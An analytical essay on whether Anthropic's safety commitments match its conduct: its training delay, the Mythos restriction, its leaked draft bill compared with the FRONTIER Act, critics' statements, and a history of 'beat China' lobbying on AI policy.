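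Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, since they never saw the original schedule and will not see training begin. This is mostly true, but the same post includes some of the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on October 26, among the risks it listed for investors. Companies face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus, and a warning about slower progress is unlikely to help sell shares. METR's staff inside Anthropic could provide further evidence by confirming when training starts and what the company finished beforehand.

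In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The rule is a useful trial, but it is probably so easy to follow that outsiders will learn little from Anthropic's compliance.

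thezvi promised in April to admit being wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused "for an extended period" at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count. An extension in January, with a competitor about to overtake, would be much stronger evidence.

### Claude Mythos Preview and claims of danger

In April 2026 Anthropic said that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because the model was so good at hacking. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. A claim like this can also advertise how powerful a model is.

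Outsiders can test such a claim by asking whether the danger was real and whether the company gave anything up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, that is, to turn known weaknesses into working attacks. It put this jump about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws. Anthropic therefore had good grounds for caution, but the evidence did not support every alarming story about the model.

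Seven months is also roughly how long a restriction could be useful. If other developers were following the trend, they would have had similar abilities by about November, whatever Anthropic did. Giving defenders early access makes sense then, because they can fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models.

Of these recent cases, the Mythos restriction is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial loss for safety. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, but several months without general sales of its best model must have been expensive. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The timing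 fits Anthropic's explanation that it was waiting for adequate safeguards. It would also fit a plan to build demand, though four months is a long time to let competitors catch up for publicity.

### Slowing down together

A joint slowdown would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone. Suppose two companies each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If racing while the other slows down is worth 5, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. An agreement would then hold only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 1. If racing alone is worth 3 instead, perhaps because it is dangerous for the company too, each prefers to slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so conditional promises and reliable inspection could be enough.

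Executives who say they would slow down if others did are claiming to be in the second situation. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. The American and Chinese governments rejected the idea. The executives gave nothing up by expressing support, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do. Independent evaluators could make an agreement more credible by confirming that each company had slowed down.

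American antitrust law is another obstacle. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

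Competitors that agree to produce less or improve more slowly take a real legal risk, because customers can lose out. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. But the law prohibits agreements, and companies can make similar decisions without agreeing to. The subscribers would have to show more than that executives praised the same idea in public.

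Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, but a broad one might let companies coordinate on prices or products in the name of safety. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, let companies share information about dangerous incidents but forbid them to discuss release dates.

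Antitrust law does not prevent a company from pausing on its own, as Anthropic's delay shows. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict them all. A company that blames antitrust law for not slowing down can therefore lobby for a rule that binds its competitors too.

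## Comparing a company's safety statements with its lobbying

Companies describe their views on regulation in speeches and essays, but legislators work from letters, amendments and draft bills. Anyone checking a company's sincerity can take one public statement, find the text the company asked legislators to adopt at around the same time, and compare the two clause by clause. The most informative clauses set out which companies a rule covers, who examines them, who can stop a dangerous model, which other laws the rule overrides and who can update it.

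It also helps to compare a proposal's text with current law and the strongest competing bill, because even a modest proposal may improve on having no law, and one that looks impressive may replace something stronger.

### Early cases in Brussels and California

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that regulating AI was essential. A month later, TIME reported on documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 to soften its AI Act. OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not in itself a high-risk system, a classification that would have brought strict legal requirements. The two positions are partly compatible, because Altman had asked the Senate to license only models above a certain level of capability, and GPT-3 would probably have fallen below it. But nothing in his testimony indicated that OpenAI had tried to keep its existing products out of the EU's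 high-risk category.

California's SB 1047 caused a bigger fight in 2024. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and some opponents warned that it would help China. *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, from Digital Liberty, an advocacy site that opposes most AI regulation, loosely describes this bill about catastrophes as making developers liable for "harmful" uses of AI.

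Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047 instead of opposing it outright. A LessWrong post, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, discusses the company's letter, which proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would hold companies responsible for catastrophes that occurred instead of deciding beforehand what precautions they should take. Legislators then removed the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred and dropped a planned agency. Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

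Anthropic was thus more supportive than OpenAI, Google or Meta, but it also wanted weaker enforcement, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Deterrence through lawsuits is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's later and milder law, in September 2025. It said the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and praised the law's exemptions for smaller companies. A company gives up little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does, so the endorsement is only modest evidence of commitment. Still, Anthropic supported a binding law while competitors were asking for less. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that OpenAI asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws and put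 a "purely voluntary" national framework in their place. Google and Meta also asked for preemption. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because it would have left the country with neither state rules nor a federal plan.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

By June 2026 Amodei was asking for much more than transparency. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him writing that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards. Anthropic published a policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, at the same time, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the framework.

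Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That description is accurate but omits how hard the ability would be to use.

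The best bill to compare with Anthropic's is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Hashim compared the two bills in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) and found Anthropic's much weaker. The table lists the main differences.

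| Clause | Anthropic's public position | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Models should face rigorous testing and auditing (June 2026) | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence, which the department can revoke |
| Blocking a model | Unsafe releases "should be blocked or reversed" (June 2026) | The department asks a federal judge for an order | The department issues the order itself |
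| Court's role | No detailed position | Decides every question afresh before a model has to stop | Reviews a final order and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful |
| State laws | Should remain unless the federal law is at least as rigorous as Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, and stops states from suspending models | Overrides rules on the same three subjects |
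| Updating | Regulators should be able to update rules (September 2025) | The department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | The department sets minimum standards for safety frameworks and reviews them yearly |

The bills also have more in common than some critics suggest. News reports emphasised that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers. Under both bills, the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to stop a model because of such a risk, and developers would choose and pay their own evaluators.

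### Evaluators and emergency orders

Developers choose their evaluators, so it matters a lot who is allowed to be one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act would counter this by requiring the Commerce Department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the Act would also protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the department would have to use its licensing power well.

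The bills differ most on emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model with a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would last at most 45 days, but the Secretary could follow it with a 90-day final order, renewable on a new finding of danger. Until the final order, courts could intervene only on constitutional claims. A developer might therefore have to keep a model switched off for about six weeks before a judge could consider whether the order was justified.

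Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge first. According to Hashim, the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

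The FRONTIER Act's procedure is better suited to a model that could do great damage within hours, while Anthropic's offers more protection against an administration that might punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic has good reason to worry about such an administration, since the Pentagon cut ties with it in February and the government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock noted that the draft was weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a hostile president could most easily abuse. Congress could address both dangers by letting the department act at once and requiring a judge to review the order within days.

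### Overriding the states

Anthropic's draft would also have restricted the states, which fear of a hostile president doesn't explain. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at closely related state laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. Anthropic's draft would have overridden similar state laws and would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now.

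The clearest conflict between Anthropic's statements and its draft bill concerns state law. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores argued that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have overridden state law at all. Bores had an obvious interest in protecting his own law, but readers can check his argument against the texts.

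Preemption also makes it more important that federal officials can update the rules. If Congress removes state safety laws and gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards, only another act of Congress can strengthen the federal rules. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for licensing evaluators instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. The bill is less flexible about which companies it covers, because officials could raise its size thresholds, which would exempt more developers, but could not lower them.

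Critics also liked parts of Anthropic's draft. Hashim thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research. Bullock preferred its requirement that developers employ evaluators continuously, and its rules on evaluators' access to information. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done. Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes as thezvi, was much harsher, but said in that first post that he had not had time to read the bill and was relying on people who had.

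### Anthropic's reply and Amodei's five principles

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said that the draft translated the June framework into legal language because policymakers had asked to see it, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted to become law. He said Anthropic had to address preemption because some members of Congress would not support a bill without limits on further regulation. He promised to revise that part to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down its models.

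Cimino defended involving a court, comparing it to urgent workplace safety cases, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz objected that a workplace regulator can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. The comparison supports going to a judge, but also a much faster procedure than the critics saw in the draft. Cimino added that the damage threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

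On November 30 Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and matching the pace of AI development to progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in a Greek technology publication, gives more of the detail:

- Risk assessments would cover models that a company trains or uses internally, as well as those it releases.
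- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
- Evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to that of employees.
- A more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve future models.
- The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards.

Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed and companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they followed the new rules. These principles address most of the complaints about the October draft, including those about licensing and state law. But they are still an outline, and do not specify what evidence the government would need to block a model or whether a judge would have to approve first. Anthropic's next bill will show whether it has accepted the criticism.

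The politics had also changed. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, when stricter rules are more likely to pass. Amodei may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents, or Anthropic may have adapted to rules it could no longer prevent.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

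On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning about it, using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation".

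The signers disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. They include psychologist Steven Pinker, economist Oliver Hart, computer scientist Judea Pearl and several Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. The leaders of groups that want to pause AI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster development under the name Beff Jezos. This mix makes it unlikely that one faction simply recruited its friends. But most of the signers have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, so their number adds little to the evidence.

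Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) supports its charge with a 2023 investor presentation about an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its code and that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This is good evidence that Anthropic is automating its research as fast as it warns others against doing, but weaker evidence that it is alone in this or intends to remove humans from the process. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a Google employee as saying in September that Google was also seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and Amodei as calling the fully automated version "dangerous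 and ill-advised".

Amodei's account supports the charge about branding. In his November essay, he wrote that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He presents this as a way to make competitors copy good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The branding would mislead people only if Anthropic kept the reputation after weakening the practice, so this charge depends on the one about its safety pledges.

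Anthropic did drop its commitment to pause, but it announced and defended the change, so it is unfair to say it did so "quietly". That word better describes some earlier revisions.

The institute cites the amendments to SB 1047 and the leaked draft bill as evidence for its charge about lobbying. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of also trying to weaken New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic had given feedback on that bill and still had concerns after legislators improved it, partly because it found some definitions too unclear to follow. Asking for clearer definitions doesn't necessarily weaken a bill, so readers would need to see the proposed wording to judge the accusation. The leaked draft is much better evidence because its wording is public.

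The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" goes further than these charges. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is about the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. The statement also does not compare Anthropic with other developers, and Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's own safety index in July.

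The wording of the accusation is also worth checking. The Future of Life Institute quotes the statement as calling for people to "curb Anthropic's political influence", but that phrase is not in the published text.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). In an essay 12 days later, Amodei defended the company's general approach. He acknowledged a "real tension" between leading the field and speeding it up, and admitted many mistakes, but argued that Anthropic's record justified its strategy.

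Some of the accusers have interests of their own. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, and the center's sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic helped to soften. Igor Babuschkin, one of the signers, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Thomas Wolf, another signer, co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes models that compete with Claude. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI than Anthropic has accepted. These interests don't make the prospectus or the leaked bill less reliable as evidence.

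### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics say Anthropic wants too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic sold its models to many start-ups and had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53 placed its main duties only on large companies.

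In an opinion column, Wilcox (2026), a software engineer and business adviser, makes a broader version of the charge, arguing that Anthropic uses alarming predictions to win support for limits on chip exports and to cast suspicion on open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, and Wilcox argues that they threaten Anthropic's business of selling access to a closed one. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about Amodei's five principles, objecting that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut others out. Le Pogam also thought Amodei had paid too little attention to the officials who would have the power to stop a model, a concern that also seems to appear in Anthropic's own October draft.

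These critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist who was working to override the state laws that Anthropic supported. In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), he says a patchwork of state rules would "stifle innovation" and endanger America's lead. Discrediting the best-known corporate supporter of such rules would have helped him. Le Pogam's company depends on a market with few barriers to entry. Wilcox offers no evidence that Anthropic's staff disbelieve their own warnings.

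### Testing both charges

Both groups of critics call Anthropic's lobbying self-serving, but one says it wants too little regulation and the other says it wants rules that hurt rivals. If the first charge is right, we would expect the company's proposals to be weaker than current law or the leading competing bill, leave it in control of its examiners, and make enforcement slow or unlikely. If the second is right, we would expect its proposals to cost rivals much more than they cost the company. It might support duties that it already meets but others do not, high fixed costs that only large companies can absorb, or restrictions on products it doesn't sell. Support for a strict rule that costs the company at least as much as its rivals would be evidence against both charges.

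Most clauses in the October draft fit the charge that Anthropic wanted too little regulation. Compared with the FRONTIER Act, they would have made it easier to satisfy evaluators and harder to block models. These clauses would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so they are a poor way to hurt rivals.

The draft's likely size thresholds support the charge of regulatory capture somewhat better. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the June framework covered developers of very large models if they had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework would therefore cover a developer of such models that earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $1.2 billion on AI research. Over three years, that developer would earn $1.8 billion and spend $3.6 billion, well below the $5 billion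 in revenue and $10 billion in spending at which the FRONTIER Act would require a licensed evaluator. The Act would require only a yearly audit of whether the company followed its own safety framework.

If the draft kept the June thresholds, it would therefore have required fuller outside evaluation from some mid-sized competitors that the FRONTIER Act would spare. An evaluation costing $10 million a year would take 1.7% of this developer's revenue, but 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. Without licensing, however, the smaller company could have looked for a cheaper evaluator, and most start-ups would have had no obligations. The draft's requirements are at most weak evidence of an attempt to keep rivals out.

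The accusation of regulatory capture fits chip controls better. Alongside his five principles, Amodei called for blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for stronger measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so Anthropic would benefit commercially from slowing them down. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for independent evidence that the controls would improve security, though it doesn't prove that they wouldn't.

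Massachusetts is a harder case for both groups of critics. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies about a state Senate proposal. The proposal would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, more often than the FRONTIER Act's minimum of every six months. Anthropic apparently viewed the proposal more favourably than the other companies did, whereas a company that simply wanted as little regulation as possible would have sided with Google and OpenAI.

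The rule would do little to disadvantage Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic already had evaluators inside the company, so the proposal might have cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing, but OpenAI also has embedded evaluators, Google can easily afford them, and small start-ups would not be covered. Supporting the proposal is better evidence of commitment than endorsing SB 53 was, because Anthropic would have to let evaluators in every four months even if it later preferred not to.

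Anthropic's October draft, however, would have overridden this rule, because the draft covered state requirements for outside evaluation. Under Amodei's November principles, Massachusetts could keep the rule. Legislators there could ask Anthropic to promise in writing to oppose any federal bill that overrides the rule without replacing it with something at least as strict.

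## Tracing national-interest appeals through AI lawmaking since 2017

Companies and investors who lobby on AI in Washington often argue that the policy they want would help the United States stay ahead of China. Since 2017 they have used this argument to ask for government money, lighter privacy and copyright rules, more electricity and an end to state AI laws. Before judging whether China is in fact racing, a legislator who hears the argument can look up who has used it before, what they wanted and whether they got it.

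### Recording an appeal

A useful record has six entries:

- the speaker
- the audience
- the threat, in the speaker's own words
- the policy requested
- the speaker's commercial stake in that policy
- the outcome, with its date

The record should also note any evidence that the appeal changed the outcome. A bill that fails after a campaign that mentioned China may have failed for other reasons. The evidence is somewhat better if decision-makers repeat the argument, and better still if they give it as their reason. It is strongest when a decision-maker drops a settled plan right after hearing the appeal and has no other obvious reason to. The record should include failed appeals too, because someone who collects only successes will conclude that the argument always works.

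Much of the history below comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is based on the paper *When the Chips Are Down* by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. The article's author and Transformer's editor both worked on the paper, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The funder has close links with Anthropic, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and funded two research organisations that the article credits with shaping American chip controls. It is somewhat reassuring that the article criticises the funder's allies along with everyone else.

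The original documents are still worth finding because published accounts can conflict. Transformer reports that Scale AI, a military contractor, ran its 2025 advertisement "America Must Win the AI War" in The Washington Post, while The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China* says it ran in The Wall Street Journal.

### From a sales pitch to a national commission

The earliest appeal by a frontier developer fits the record neatly.

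| Entry | Altman's pitch |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Sam Altman of OpenAI, from 2017 |
| Audience | US intelligence officials |
| Threat | China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| Request | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Commercial stake | OpenAI would receive the money |
| Outcome | An official looked into the claim and dismissed it |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The story comes from a New Yorker investigation that its reporters discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, officials asked Altman for a source and he replied, "I've heard things." The official who investigated concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions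 From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese project. Most legislators lack the access to intelligence that let these officials check Altman's claim.

In April 2018, when the Senate questioned him about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes for the hearing. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) quotes his prepared answer to a question about breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Facebook had an obvious stake in both issues.

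Five years later, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. But legislators were deadlocked for other reasons too, including a long dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws, so the timing is weak evidence that national-interest appeals caused the delay. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 to separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp, despite the warning about a break-up.

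In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued that four antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. Twelve former defence officials made a similar case in a letter. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. President Biden had rejected the argument that July, in an order stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. China's government was also tightening antitrust enforcement against its own technology companies, which weakened the claim that only American firms faced such limits. None of the four bills became law.

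The National Security Commission on AI had much more influence. Congress created it, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. In 2021 it warned that the United States would probably lose its lead in AI to China within a decade if the government did not act. It asked for more research funding, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

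In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the work behind them to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. An official's involvement in both writing a recommendation and carrying it out is much better evidence of influence than two events happening in the same year. The call for a fivefold increase in AI spending was less successful. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI grew by a factor of 2.25, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

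The commission's members had many industry ties, but its work can't be explained simply as industry escaping rules. Export controls cost American chip companies sales, and the commission also described the concentration of AI in a few large firms as a threat to competitiveness.

### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their legislators. The site warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm had a clear stake as an investor in AI companies. Legislators passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

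This is weak evidence that the appeal worked. Newsom said he objected to the bill's focus on large models, and a year later he signed SB 53, although opponents could have made the same argument about China against it. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece critical of the industry, notes that the bill's opponents also relied heavily on ordinary economic arguments, and suggests that security arguments work best in Washington.

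Some testimony supports that view. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he raises China, policymakers who had favoured regulation start talking about American companies winning. He is describing his own persuasiveness, so his account needs support from someone else. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, offered some when he said that his party would not back significant AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American technological dominance. But he may have been giving a patriotic reason for a position his party would have taken anyway.

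### OpenAI's 2025 submission

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. The proposals' opening paragraph describes a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and contrasts "American-led AI built on democratic principles" with "autocratic, authoritarian AI". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found one in every policy proposal.

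OpenAI extended the national-interest appeal to copyright when it asked the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy warns* (2025) quotes the company as calling this "a matter of national security" and citing the rapid progress of DeepSeek. American developers would have higher costs if they had to license everything and Chinese developers did not. But developers also had a lot of money at stake. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors over pirated books. A licensing scheme could also pay authors without denying developers the data, so the security argument does not establish who should bear the cost.

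The government's later decisions matched many of the requests.

| Request | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Faster construction of data centres | The July 2025 Action Plan promised to fast-track AI infrastructure |
| More use of AI by government | The plan called for faster purchasing, especially by the Pentagon |
| Relief from state AI laws | The plan discouraged them, but Congress has not overridden them |
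| Protection for training on copyrighted works | In March 2026 the White House called such training lawful but left the question to the courts |

Verdict reports that OpenAI tied the request on state laws to China too, arguing that fragmented rules could give the country a competitive edge. The Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) gives the administration's position on copyright.

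President Trump's January order had made American "global dominance" in AI official policy, and OpenAI quoted it at the top of its submission. The company may have put its requests into words the administration already liked, so the match does not show that OpenAI persuaded anyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that by May, when Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", leading senators of both parties were talking about beating China.

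Earlier hearings offer better evidence about who influenced whom. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses first linked lightly regulated AI development to American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. This is evidence that the witnesses influenced how senators spoke, but not that they influenced how senators voted.

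OpenAI made a more specific appeal in October 2025, when it asked for more electricity. It wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51, about 12% as much. Anyone can check those figures. They are directly relevant to the request because data centres need power, but they would not support a request about copyright or state safety laws.

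### Preemption from 2025 to December 2026

Despite appeals to the national interest, Congress has not yet passed a law that overrides state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz added a provision to a budget bill that would have withheld funds from states that enforced AI laws over the next ten years. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements that year about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

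The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, on an amendment from the Republican Marsha Blackburn. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, presents the vote as a defeat for AI companies. Butler directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against preemption. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. But the argument about China failed to save the provision. According to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*, by March 2026 supporters had twice failed to attach preemption to unrelated bills and were planning to try again with a children's online safety package.

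Trump tried another route on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It also made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that the task force existed but the Commerce Department's list had stalled. On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's could conflict with federal rules and so be invalid.

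Colorado is the state where federal pressure is most likely to have had an effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that, according to EPIC, removed many safety and testing requirements. But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so its legislators had doubts before the lawsuits. If the lawsuits did make legislators act sooner, they were responding to the risk of losing in court rather than to arguments about China.

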